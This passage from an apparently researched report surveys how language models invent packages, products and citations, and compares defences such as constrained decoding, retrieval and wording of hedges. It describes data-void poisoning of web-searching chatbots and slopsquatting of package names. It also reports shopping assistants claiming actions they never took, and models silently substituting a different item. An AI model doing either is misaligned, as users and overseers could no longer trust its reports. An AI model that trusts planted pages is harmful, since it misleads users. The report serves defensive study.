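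*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to package names. One of its examples of an invented name is `google-protobuf`. The real package for Protocol Buffers, a data format from Google, is `protobuf`. Suppose a user asks how to install Protocol Buffers, and the permitted list contains only the real names `protobuf`, `google-auth` and `google-cloud-storage`. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

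| Written so far | Model's preferences for the next token | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| `pip install` | `google` 70%, `protobuf` 20%, others 10% | `google` 78%, `protobuf` 22% |
| `pip install google` | `-` 95%, end of name 5% | `-` 100% |
| `pip install google-` | `protobuf` 90%, `auth` 6%, `cloud` 2%, others 2% | `auth` 75%, `cloud` 25% |
| `pip install google-cloud` | `-storage` 60%, others 40% | `-storage` 100% |

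In the second row, the system doesn't let the name end at `google`, because `google` isn't a complete name on this list. In the third row, it blocks the invented name, but by then the model has already written `google-` and the system can't go back. Multiplying along each path gives `google-auth` 58% of the time, `protobuf` 22% and `google-cloud-storage` 19%. The command now always names a real package, but in this example it names the right one only slightly more often than before.

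PackMonitor blocks package names that are not on a list of 706,618 real names from PyPI. Applying the list to everything the model writes would make ordinary sentences impossible, so PackMonitor applies it only in code blocks, from `pip install` to the end of the line. Building the structure that tracks which names are still possible takes about four seconds for a list this long, so the system builds it once and reloads it in under a tenth of a second.

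Liu and colleagues tested five open models from 2023 and 2024, each on 1,000 automatically generated tasks. The counts of real packages are calculated from their totals.

| Model | Invented before | Invented after | Real packages named before | Real packages named after | Added time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 0% | 1,692 | 1,648 | 0.25 s |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 0% | 941 | 1,514 | 0.58 s |
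| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 0% | 535 | 529 | 0.06 s |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 0% | 1,543 | 1,526 | 0.25 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 0% | 1,866 | 1,938 | 0.12 s |

The added time is small, though CodeLlama's exceeds the range of 0.05 to 0.3 seconds in the researchers' summary. The zeros were guaranteed unless the program had a bug, because the system blocks every name that isn't on the list and the test counts those same names as invented. HumanEval scores didn't change, but HumanEval asks for functions, not installation commands, so the blocking would rarely, if ever, have been active.

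The guarantee also doesn't cover everything a developer might copy from an answer, because PackMonitor doesn't check import statements, prose explanations or the files in which projects list their packages. The code in an answer could still import an invented package while the command above it installs a different, real one.

Constrained decoding also requires control over the model's token probabilities. Companies that use a closed model through an API usually depend on the provider's implementation. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) reports a maximum of 1,000 permitted values for OpenAI's structured outputs and failures at about 120 for Google's Gemini. That might be enough for a phone company's plans, but not for the packages on PyPI. The method itself can handle longer lists. On models they ran themselves, the two Amazon researchers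 could prepare a list of 10,000 values in under a tenth of a second.

### Real names that are wrong for the task

A registry can confirm that a package exists, but not that it does what the user wants. Spracklen and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for a fast Python web framework for large-scale use. Before training, the model recommended `wsgi` and `asgi`, which are technical standards, not packages. During training, `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` gradually replaced them. The lookup counted both replacements as equally good, but only `uvicorn` is a sensible choice. `wsgiref` comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it, and as a basic reference implementation it's a poor foundation for a fast framework.

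Djire and colleagues tried to measure usefulness in their tests of small models. They wrote each task from the description of a real package, then checked what share of a model's recommendations were either that package or one of the nine with the most similar descriptions. On average, only about 15% were. The true share of useful recommendations is probably higher, because similar descriptions are a rough guide and a good answer may also need packages of quite different kinds. Still, the result shows a large gap between naming a real package and naming a suitable one.

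Neither Adaptive Unlearning nor PackMonitor included a test of this kind. CodeLlama named 61% more real packages with PackMonitor than without it, but nobody checked whether the additional packages were useful.

A wrong real name can be worse for the user than an invented one. If nobody has registered the invented name, the installation fails and the user knows something is wrong. If the command installs `google-auth` when the user needed `protobuf`, the installation succeeds and the problem appears later as a confusing error. Blocking invented names may well be worthwhile anyway, because it protects the user from an attacker who later registers one. But if the model gives a wrong real name instead, the mistake is harder to notice, and a test that counts only invented names will score it as a success.

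### Questions whose right answer is "there isn't one"

Sometimes no package does what the user wants, or the user asks for a package that doesn't exist. Once PackMonitor is active, the model can't express this, because it can only output the name of a real package. A user who asks for the command to install an invented package will therefore get a command for a different one, possibly without any explanation. The model could still write in prose that the package doesn't exist, but PackMonitor doesn't make that more likely.

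A developer could let the model decline to name a package by adding a list entry that means "no suitable package", which the program would turn into a message for the user. To choose that entry at the right time, the model would still need the same ability to recognize an unfamiliar name that abstention training tries to use.

Adaptive Unlearning doesn't teach this either. When an answer contains only invented packages, the loss lowers the probability of those names but doesn't train the model to give a different answer. The test prompts all asked for code that needs packages, so "I don't know of one" was never the best answer. Adding such replies should be possible. Spracklen and colleagues mention earlier work by Tan and colleagues that builds a fallback such as "I'm not sure" into unlearning. A reward for abstaining could serve the same purpose.

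The gap matters because models usually go along with requests that name an invented package, as Dasu and colleagues found. Neither method has been tried on such requests. Adaptive Unlearning might help if it makes the model less likely to repeat an invented name, but it could equally lead the model to substitute a real package without mentioning the change.

### When the list itself is wrong

Spracklen and colleagues rejected simple filtering in 2024 because attackers can register the names that models invent, a practice called slopsquatting, which puts malicious packages on the list. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) makes the same objection to registry lookups, which catch only unregistered names. PackMonitor would also let through a malicious package that is on its list.

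The consequences are worse for Adaptive Unlearning. If an attacker registers `quickplot` before the developer downloads the list, the program labels the name as real, and training makes the model more likely to produce it instead of less. Nothing in the process would reveal the mistake. Churilov found that few invented names get registered, so few labels would change, but attackers would presumably choose the names that models invent most often.

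BOUND's labelling rule gives some protection because it counts a package as real only if PyPI had a release of it before the model's knowledge cutoff. A name that an attacker registered after seeing the finished model invent it would still count as invented. The rule also rejects every legitimate package first published after the cutoff. This probably does little harm in training, because the model has almost no information about those packages. But the rule would be a bad choice for blocking names, since the model couldn't recommend a new package even with its documentation in the prompt.

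Developers could also permit only well-known packages, but the 20,000 most popular make up less than 3% of PyPI. The stricter the list, the more often the system will treat something real as if it didn't exist. An old list has the same effect, so a user who asked PackMonitor for a package newer than the list would get a command for a different package.

A registry lookup can also reject correct answers, such as Python's `os` and most other standard-library modules. Adaptive Unlearning counts any name that fails the lookup as invented. If the model listed `os` among the packages its code requires, training would suppress a harmless answer, and the measured rate of invented packages would fall without the model inventing fewer of them. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. Adding standard-library module names to the list of real names would prevent it.

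### Lists outside software

A company that keeps a complete catalogue can use the same techniques on its own products. Su, Heldt and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, describe a recommendation system at YouTube in which a language model picks a video by generating its code, a short sequence of tokens. Without restrictions, the model sometimes generates codes that belong to no video, or to one that is too old to recommend. The researchers restricted it to a list of 20 million recent videos, which added 0.033 milliseconds per token. *GrocLM* (2026) similarly restricts a model to a grocery shop's list of product categories, and the shop can add a category by updating the list without retraining the model.

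These systems always have something to recommend, so forcing them to choose from the list does no harm. But if a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a Lego Brickharp, a chatbot that can only write names from the catalogue might describe another Lego set instead of explaining that the shop has no Brickharp. In this case, it is more useful to let the chatbot consult the catalogue than to limit it to the names listed there.

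A list of names also doesn't prevent false claims about features. The chatbot could name a real phone plan and still invent its cancellation fee. A company could restrict the fee to values in its database, but it would have to do this separately for every kind of fact customers ask about, and make sure the system looked up the right plan.

Nobody has a complete list of all products and companies. A developer who used Britain's tax registers to label training examples would mark more than half of the country's private businesses as invented, and the training would suppress the names of real plumbers and hairdressers. Using the registers to block names would prevent the model from mentioning those businesses at all. A package name missing from a list is nearly always invented, but a missing small business is usually real, so both methods would produce false denials, which neither was designed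 to measure.

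## How much does looking the product up help?

Looking a product up can give a model facts it never learned, including ones newer than its training data. How much this helps depends on whether the search finds the right page and whether the model sticks to what is on it. In tests on code, documentation helped a model use rare functions, but irrelevant documentation made it much worse at common ones. Web search made models cite far fewer nonexistent sources, but many of their claims still weren't in the sources they cited. A product may also exist even if a search finds nothing.

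### Documentation for rare and common functions

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks. Each task is a short program that stops just before a call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service, with a comment describing what the call should do. The model has to write the call, which counts as valid only if it uses the right function with arguments that the function accepts, so a call to a real but wrong function also fails.

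GPT-4o, now long out of date, wrote valid calls for 93.66% of the functions that appear more than 100 times in The Stack v2, but only 38.58% of those that appear ten times or fewer. The Stack v2 is a large public collection of code for training models.

The researchers then let the models consult documentation. The model drafted a call, the system looked up functions with similar names, and the model tried again with their documentation in its prompt. To imitate an imperfect search, they made the system find the right function's documentation only half the time.

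| GPT-4o | Valid calls, common functions | Valid calls, rare functions | Valid calls, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.66% | 38.58% | 66.40% |
| Documentation every time | 54.63% | 47.94% | 51.45% |
| Documentation only when the draft looks doubtful | 94.15% | 55.43% | 74.60% |

Under the rule in the last row, the system fetches documentation if the drafted function isn't in an index of real functions, or if the model gave any part of the function's name a probability below 0.8. It fetched documentation for 3% of common functions and 51% of rare ones. The rule worked better than always fetching documentation, even on rare functions, probably because irrelevant pages had led the model to abandon some correct drafts.

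Checking the index alone works less well than always giving the model documentation. The small model StarCoder2-3B wrote valid calls for 36% of rare functions with the first method and 46% with the second. The index check misses some errors because a model can draft a call to a real function that does the wrong thing for the task.

Confirming that something exists also does little to help a model get its details right. In a test where the system always found the right function, giving StarCoder2-3B only the function's name raised the share of its calls that were valid from 42% to 53%. Adding the list of arguments raised it to 87%.

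*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) found the same two problems in code that contacts web services directly. Its benchmark, WAPIIBench, has 395 tasks, one for each operation offered by Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The models had no documentation. Among programs that ran, 9% of GPT-4o's and 14–39% of the open models' used a web address that the service doesn't have. GPT-4o solved 60% of the tasks, and only 77% even when the researchers supplied the correct address.

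The benchmark doesn't test whether documentation would fix this, but the way the researchers built it suggests it might help. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the tasks and reference answers with each service's full specification in its prompt, and only 9 of the 395 answers conflicted with the specification. This isn't a fair comparison, because Gemini chose its own tasks and the researchers had to correct 58 of them for other reasons. Full specifications are also long. Slack's has about 126,000 tokens, more than most of the tested models could take in at once.

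### Retrieval compared with other defences

In a paper at ASE '26, a software engineering conference, Djire and colleagues compared seven defences against invented packages, using eight small open models and four programming languages. Retrieval, which added five entries from the language's package registry to the prompt, and self-refinement worked much as in Spracklen and colleagues' tests. The other five defences change how the model picks each token. The simplest, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The other four adjust the choice using a second model or the model's own earlier layers.

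Retrieval had the lowest average rate of invented packages, at 18.1%, compared with 29.7% without a defence and 25.6% with either greedy decoding or self-refinement. The paper's abstract reports that retrieval reduced the rate in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but the detailed results show a reduction in 24. Retrieval had the lowest rate of any method in 19.

The researchers repeated the comparison with their prompts that name an invented package. The table gives the share of named packages that were invented, calculated from the published rates with each model weighted equally.

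| Language | Ordinary prompts | Ordinary prompts, with retrieval | Prompts with an invented name | Prompts with an invented name, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22% | 11% | 73% | 38% |
| JavaScript | 23% | 36% | 76% | 58% |
| Ruby | 35% | 12% | 86% | 78% |
| Rust | 38% | 13% | 57% | 63% |

On ordinary prompts, retrieval cut the fabrication rate by half or more in three languages but raised it for seven of the eight models in JavaScript. The researchers suspect a problem with their JavaScript index or the way they searched it. If so, a search tool could make a company's model fabricate more, so the company should test the tool on its own products first.

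When the prompt contained an invented name, retrieval still helped a lot in Python but very little in Ruby, and the average rate of invented packages rose in Rust. This may be because a search for a nonexistent package returns real packages that resemble it, with no indication that the requested one doesn't exist. Self-refinement did slightly better than retrieval in JavaScript and Ruby and clearly better in Rust, where 54% of the packages were still invented. Methods that change how the model picks tokens were unreliable because they don't check whether a package exists.

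A defence can also lower the rate by making a model name fewer packages, including useful ones. Djire and colleagues therefore calculated a package utility score. It combines precision, the share of recommendations that match the task's original package or similar ones, with recall, the share of that reference set that the model recommended:

utility = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

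Suppose the set has ten packages and the model recommends four, two of which are in the set. Precision is then 50%, recall is 20% and utility is about 29%. A model that recommends no packages has zero utility, even though it invents none.

The average score was 15.5% when the reference set held only the original package and 4.3% when it held ten, mainly because few answers list many alternatives. The absolute scores therefore mean little, but they are still useful for ranking the defences. Greedy decoding scored highest with every version of the reference set. Retrieval had the lowest average rate of invented packages, but it isn't in this ranking and the researchers left it out of their test on complete programs, so the study can't show whether the real packages it led to were useful.

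### Web search and questions with a false premise

Searching can make a model less likely to reject a question that rests on a false premise. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool. They used 1,188 questions, matching unanswerable ones with similar answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions had a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" With search, the models abstained on 61% of these false-premise questions, down from 70%, although they correctly answered 65% of the matching answerable questions, up from 51%.

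More than half of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 83% to 34%. Without it, the average drop is about four percentage points, and two of the larger models abstained slightly more often with search. Search can clearly do harm here, but not to every model.

Whether models abstained depended heavily on what the search returned. In one comparison, six models abstained on 89–99% of unanswerable questions when every retrieved document suggested that the question had no answer, but on only 16–20% when every document seemed to support an answer. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since the researchers didn't assign the documents at random. Only 13–22% of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that there was no answer.

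Pages saying that a product doesn't exist are probably even rarer. Hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Lego has never made a Brickharp, but there are thousands of pages about other Lego sets, and a model could mistake one of them for evidence that the Brickharp exists. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question saying that it couldn't be answered, abstention rose by less than four percentage points, possibly because the search ranked those documents too low. Putting examples of good abstentions in the prompt raised abstention more, from 50% to 63%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about two points.

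None of these questions was about an invented product. Jung and Gonen's impression was that search usually helps commercial chatbots with invented names. Both findings could be right, because a search for an odd name like "Airsicol" may return nothing, which is a useful warning, while a search about tigers returns many pages and so gives no such warning.

A search result can also be false. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, picked 56 topics on which the web had little reliable information and published one misleading page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The systems used the page's content or linked to it in 31% of the tests, and in 42% when the page was on a site that search engines could easily find. When they used its content, they included a warning only 27% of the time.

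Many of the topics weren't invented terms, so 31% isn't the rate for nonexistent products. But a seller could use the method by making up a supplement, filling the web with praise for it and waiting for people to ask a chatbot whether it is safe. False pages can also mislead a chatbot without anyone intending it. The article that sent tourists to the nonexistent Weldborough Hot Springs was a web page that a chatbot could have found and cited.

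### When the source is real but the claim isn't in it

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because the source doesn't contain the claim. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately. They held conversations with models about law, research, medicine and programming, asked for citations in every area except programming, and had a judge model look up and read each source. The table shows failure rates on the research questions for two models now about a year old.

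| Model | Source doesn't exist or its details are wrong | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the false sources, but a large share of the claims remained unsupported. For example, one model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA for the claim that its questions cover facts that change over time, but the paper requires answers that don't change. Claims went unsupported partly because many of the papers the models found were PDFs they couldn't open. The judge agreed with human readers on 97% of its decisions about whether a source was right but only 88% of those about whether it supported the claim, so the last column is less certain.

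A chatbot can find the right product's page, link to it and still state a price that isn't on it. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, linked to a page that contradicted its answer about refunds. A working link may well make readers trust the answer more, and a company that checks only whether links work will miss the error.

On the programming questions, Fan and colleagues counted answers containing a nonexistent package, function or argument. With web search, the share of such answers fell from 32% to 16% for GPT-5.2 Thinking but rose from 26% to 29% for Claude Opus 4.5. Invented functions and arguments were more common than invented packages.

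### Shopping assistants with a catalogue

A company's own assistant should have an easier job, because it can search the company's catalogue instead of the web. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tested eight open models as assistants in a simulated shop with 10,000 products. Another model played customers, each with a hidden shopping list. A program checked the assistants' claims about prices, stock and totals, and a judge model compared their product descriptions with the catalogue.

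Between 1% and 5% of the numerical claims were wrong, but 5–25% of the claims about products' attributes had no support in the catalogue. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 30B had the highest rates of unsupported claims, at 24% and 25%, while the other six models were between 5% and 6.3%. These two models were about as accurate as the rest on numbers, so a test limited to prices would have missed their main weakness. Nobody checked the judge model against human labels, and a second judge model was somewhat stricter.

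Similar errors appear in other work on shopping agents. *Sentry* (2026), a paper on helping agents recover from their mistakes, includes a rule against inferring a product's size, colour or material from its title alone. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built with 35 experts, reports that agents struggled to base their answers on what they had found and to check several requirements at once.

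Some feature claims are hard to check even with good records. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) collected car recommendations that seven models had made, without looking anything up, for users who asked for a particular kind of drivetrain or transmission. Using government records and manufacturers' specifications, the researchers could determine whether the car matched the request in only 390 of 3,129 answers, and 34 of those conflicted with it. A car's features can depend on its year, version and country, and an answer that leaves these out can't be checked, so even a chatbot with a perfect database of cars might have to ask which version the customer means. Headphone connections were much easier to check. The researchers could do so for 795 of 924 answers and found no conflicts.

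When an assistant gives a bad answer, its developer needs to know whether the search failed or the assistant didn't use good results. *Contextually Aware E-Commerce Product Question Answering using RAG* (2025) sorts replies by whether the retrieved text was sufficient and whether the assistant answered.

| Retrieved text | Assistant answers | Assistant says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct if the answer matches the text | Over-abstention |
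| Insufficient | Probably a fabrication | Appropriate |

The bottom right cell can hide a poor search, because "I don't know" counts as appropriate even when the catalogue lists the product but the search missed it. The paper therefore also measures how often the retrieved text was enough to answer at least part of the question.

### What an empty search result shows

Suppose people ask about 1,000 names, 900 of which belong to real products. If the search finds 95% of the real products and wrongly returns a match for 5% of the invented ones, it finds nothing for 45 real products and 95 invented ones. An empty result therefore still leaves a 32% chance (45 out of 140) that the product exists.

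In general, if *p* is the share of names that are real, *c* the share of real products the search finds, and *f* the share of invented names it wrongly matches, the chance that a product exists after an empty search is

*p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

The table keeps *p* at 90% and *f* at 5%.

| Real products the search finds | Empty results, real products | Empty results, invented products | Chance that the product is real |
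|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 95% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 99% | 9 | 95 | 9% |
| 100% (a complete registry) | 0 | 95 | 0% |

If an error loses 3 points, as in the section on scoring, answering "it doesn't exist" after an empty search loses about 0.3 points on average at 95% coverage and gains about 0.65 at 99%. A flat denial is therefore reasonable at 99% coverage but not at 95%. For local businesses, where a search might easily miss half, a denial would be wrong most of the time.

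Searching again can help. If a second search also found 95% of real products, and its misses were unrelated to those of the first, a product that neither search found would have only about a 2% chance of existing. In practice the misses often have the same cause. A plumber without a website won't turn up however the model words the query. But a second search would catch a misspelling or an unlucky choice of words. That is a good reason for another rule in *Sentry*, that an agent shouldn't claim no matching item exists after checking one irrelevant page of results.

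Many search tools never return an empty result. The simulated shop ranked products by similarity to the query, so it always returned something, even when nothing fitted. Between 29% and 43% of the searches for items the customer had asked for found none of them. The shop stocked everything on the customers' lists, so an assistant would have been wrong to conclude from a failed search that the shop didn't sell an item. With a tool like this, a search for a Lego Brickharp would bring up other Lego sets, and the model would have to notice that none of them is the Brickharp. A separate lookup by exact name or product number would give the model a clearer signal.

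### Training a model to search and to report finding nothing

A model that can search must decide when to search. CloudAPIBench's rule works for functions because an index shows whether the drafted name exists. Without an index, the model has to rely on its confidence or its familiarity with the name, which can mislead. In a small test by Fan and colleagues, models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones, and often answered wrongly about the real ones. A model that searched only when a name seemed completely unfamiliar would skip some of the searches it most needed, such as those for obscure real names.

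Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to search. *SAAS* (2026) describes a reward that depends on the question. If the model doesn't need to search, it receives a small penalty for every search. If it does need to, it is penalized only for searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer. If the need is unclear, there is no penalty for searching. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 points per search and the model searches three times. It loses 0.3 points on a question it could have answered from memory, but only 0.1 on one that required two searches.

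Penalizing unnecessary searches could go wrong with invented products. A model that replies "it doesn't exist" without searching will be right about every invented name, so the reward could treat searches for those names as unnecessary. But before it searches, the model often can't tell an invented product from one launched last month, so the penalty could teach it to skip searches that would have revealed a new product. Leaving searches for unfamiliar names unpenalized would avoid this, though the model would make some unnecessary searches.

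The model also has to learn to say when it has found nothing. *BAPO* (2026) observes that search agents trained with reinforcement learning almost never say "I don't know". It adds a training signal meant to teach agents to recognize when they can't answer reliably, and reports better overall reliability than other methods on four benchmarks. This point is hard to identify because it depends on the agent's plan and the quality of its search results as well as on what the model remembers.

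No one seems to have published a test of this kind of training on questions about whether products exist. A developer could create training examples by removing some real products from the search index. The model would then get the same empty results for those products as for invented ones, and in both cases it would be rewarded for saying that the search found nothing. It would be rewarded for saying that a product doesn't exist only when it had checked a complete and current list. In some examples, the search should return near misses, such as other products from the same brand, because real searches often do.

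The grader should also check that the search took place. In the simulated shop, 5–16% of the assistants' claims to have done something had no matching action in the log.

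## How should the answer be worded when the model is unsure?

A model that can't tell whether a product exists should usually say what it knows or where it searched, for example "I don't know of that phone" or "I checked the maker's website and didn't find it". Either reply can be true whether or not the phone exists. Adding a hedge such as "I think" or "probably" to a made-up description helps much less, because the customer still gets made-up details. Hedges can make people rely less on an answer, but they improve decisions only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

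### Five replies to the same question

Suppose a customer asks what the Tavrin 7 costs, and the model doesn't recognize the name.

| Reply | What it asserts | When it is false | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no Tavrin 7." | No such phone exists | The phone exists | The customer assumes that the model checked |
| "I don't know of a Tavrin 7." | The model has no information about the name | The model has information and would give it if asked another way | The customer takes it as a denial |
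| "I searched the maker's website and two phone shops and found no Tavrin 7." | The searches took place and found no such phone | The model skipped a search or overlooked a listing | Those sites wouldn't list the phone anyway |
| "Did you mean the Tavrin 6?" | Strictly nothing, but it implies that a Tavrin 6 exists | There is no Tavrin 6, so the implication is false | The Tavrin 7 is real, and the customer concludes that it isn't |
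| "The Tavrin 7 costs €499, but I may be wrong." | The phone exists and costs €499, though the answer may contain an error | The phone doesn't exist or has another price | The customer thinks that only the price is in doubt |

If the model has just checked a complete and current list, as it can for a package on PyPI, and the product isn't there, it should say plainly that the product doesn't exist.

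When a model answers from memory, the safest reply is "I don't know of a Tavrin 7," but that doesn't tell the customer what to do next. A fuller reply could be "I don't know of a Tavrin 7. My information ends in June, so it may be newer than that. The maker's website is the best place to check."

If the model says where it searched, rather than just "I couldn't find any information", the customer can judge how much the failed search means. A customer looking for a local plumber, for instance, may know that the plumber has no website, so a failed web search is weak evidence that the plumber doesn't exist. This wording is honest only if the model ran the searches, and the assistants in the simulated shop sometimes claimed to have done things they hadn't.

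"Did you mean the Tavrin 6?" works well for misspellings, but if the Tavrin 7 is real, the question politely implies that it isn't. It would be safer to start with "I don't know of a Tavrin 7" and then ask.

The last reply is a fabrication with a true caveat, much like the code that some of Dasu and colleagues' models supplied with a warning.

### How models word their abstentions

Jung and Gonen had a judge model sort PhantomBench's abstentions into five types. The examples below apply their definitions to the Tavrin 7.

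| Type | Example | Effect if the phone is invented |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | "I can't confirm that the Tavrin 7 exists." | Accurate |
| Alternative | "You may be thinking of the Tavrin 6." | Helpful if that phone is real |
| Context | "That could refer to several things. Where did you see the name?" | Harmless, but delays the answer |
| Decomposition | "The name suggests the seventh phone in a series." | The customer may take a guess as a fact |
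| Presuming existence | "The Tavrin 7 has no official price yet." | Implies that the phone is real |

PhantomBench counts all five types as abstentions, including the last, so a model could get a hallucination rate of zero while implying that every invented product is real. The last type was more common in replies about well-known things, where it is often sensible.

PhantomBench has no separate type for replies that flatly deny the thing exists, so these would presumably count as uncertainty. Its results therefore can't show how often models say "it doesn't exist" instead of "I don't know it". For the main scores, the judge is also instructed to record a fabrication only if the reply describes the thing "without sufficient caveats or uncertainty", so a description followed by a strong enough caveat could count as an abstention.

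Models used much the same mix of abstention types for invented names and rare real ones. For the median model, about 9% of abstentions would have to change type to make the two mixes identical, compared with 43% for invented and common names. A customer therefore can't learn much from the type of abstention about whether an unfamiliar product is real. The types are somewhat hard to tell apart, though. Three people who sorted 120 replies agreed only moderately with each other (0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the judge agreed with them about equally well.

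An abstention can also contain invented claims about something else. Only 23 of the 64 abstentions that Jung and Gonen read made specific claims about related things, but nearly half of those 23 included something false or invented. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", for example, Mistral 7B replied that it wasn't widely known, then described a 2017 collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport, which Jung and Gonen mark as hallucinated. The same could happen when a shop's chatbot suggests an alternative such as the Tavrin 6, so it should look the product up in the catalogue before mentioning it.

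Jung and Gonen also warn about silent substitution, in which a model answers about a different thing without saying so. One model, asked about "deathinducing excitation", described the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. Every statement in such a reply can be true, and the user will probably overlook the change. For example, a customer who asks about the Tavrin 7 may not notice that the reply gives the price of the Tavrin 6.

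Nobody knows how common this is. Jung and Gonen found 3,656 replies that the judge counted as fabrications but that never repeated the name in the question. In half of them, the name in the reply was only slightly different, and 327 of those used a name that appears in Dolma. Some were harmless corrections, such as "constant flow element" for "constantflow element". The researchers inspected 50 of the original names and found that the model had kept the same meaning for 25 and switched to something else for 20. They couldn't count larger substitutions reliably, because a search for them mostly turned up extraction errors and replies in which the model acknowledged the switch.

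A simple safeguard is to have the chatbot repeat the exact name it is answering about, so that the customer has a chance to notice a mistake. For example, it would say "The Tavrin 6 costs €449" instead of "It costs €449."

### How people react to hedges

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. Accuracy seemed to improve because people accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

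Other results are less encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. It also describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted more of an AI's recommendations when it displayed high confidence, but their decisions didn't improve. People also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

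These results could all be right, because the benefit of hedging depends on which answers are hedged. Suppose a chatbot gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and customers accept 80% of unhedged answers and 40% of hedged ones.

| Where the hedges are | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 56 | 24 | 70% |
| On all 100 answers | 28 | 12 | 70% |
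| On 20 wrong and 10 right answers | 52 | 16 | 76% |

Hedging everything prevents 12 mistakes but makes customers reject 28 more right answers. Selective hedging prevents eight mistakes and loses only four right answers.

Someone asking whether a phone exists is probably in the same position as the people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because they usually don't know either. A hedge gives them a reason to check the answer, and links can give them somewhere to check it. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cautions that citations can also increase trust when they barely support the answer.

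The effect of a hedge also depends on its strength and language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which expressing a medium level of uncertainty increased trust. In the paper's own experiments, people were more likely to disregard hedges in Japanese than in English. A chatbot that simply translates its English hedges could therefore give customers a different impression in each language.

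No one seems to have compared the five replies about the Tavrin 7 in an experiment with customers. Such an experiment would need both real and invented products, because a reply that keeps people from believing in an invented product might also discourage them from buying a real one.

### Making the words match the model's confidence

A hedge is useful only if there is something behind it. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), Yona, Aharoni and Geva propose comparing how sure an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. Later work calls a close match faithful uncertainty. For a single claim, the score is

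faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

Decisiveness is how sure the wording sounds, from 0 to 1, usually as rated by another model. Confidence is the share of repeated answers that are consistent with the claim. Suppose three of a model's ten answers to the question about the Tavrin 7 are consistent with a price of €499, so its confidence in that price is 0.3. "It costs €499" has a decisiveness of about 1, so it scores only 0.3. "It might be €499, but I'm really not sure" could have a decisiveness near 0.3 and score close to 1.

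People disagree about how sure a phrase sounds, so researchers compare a model's ratings with the average ratings of many people, as in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the rating model's scores for short answers had a correlation of 0.884 with human ratings.

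Yona, Aharoni and Geva found that nearly all the models they tested sounded sure even when their answers varied a lot. Asking the models to express uncertainty sometimes produced hedges, but these didn't match the models' confidence well. Those models are now long out of date, and Yona and colleagues cite 2025 work in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better.

A model can raise its average on this score with hedges that carry no information. The usual benchmark figure weights every level of confidence equally, so that a model can't do well merely by sounding sure about easy questions. A model that always sounds certain then gets 0.5, but one that attaches the same "perhaps" to everything, with a decisiveness of 0.5, gets 0.75.

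The main argument for faithful uncertainty is that it preserves useful answers. If a model has 100 answers that are each 60% likely to be right, abstaining on all of them avoids about 40 errors but loses about 60 correct answers. Yona and colleagues propose that the model present such answers as possibilities instead, as a doctor distinguishes a hypothesis from a firm diagnosis. They also propose using the word "hallucination" only for confident errors.

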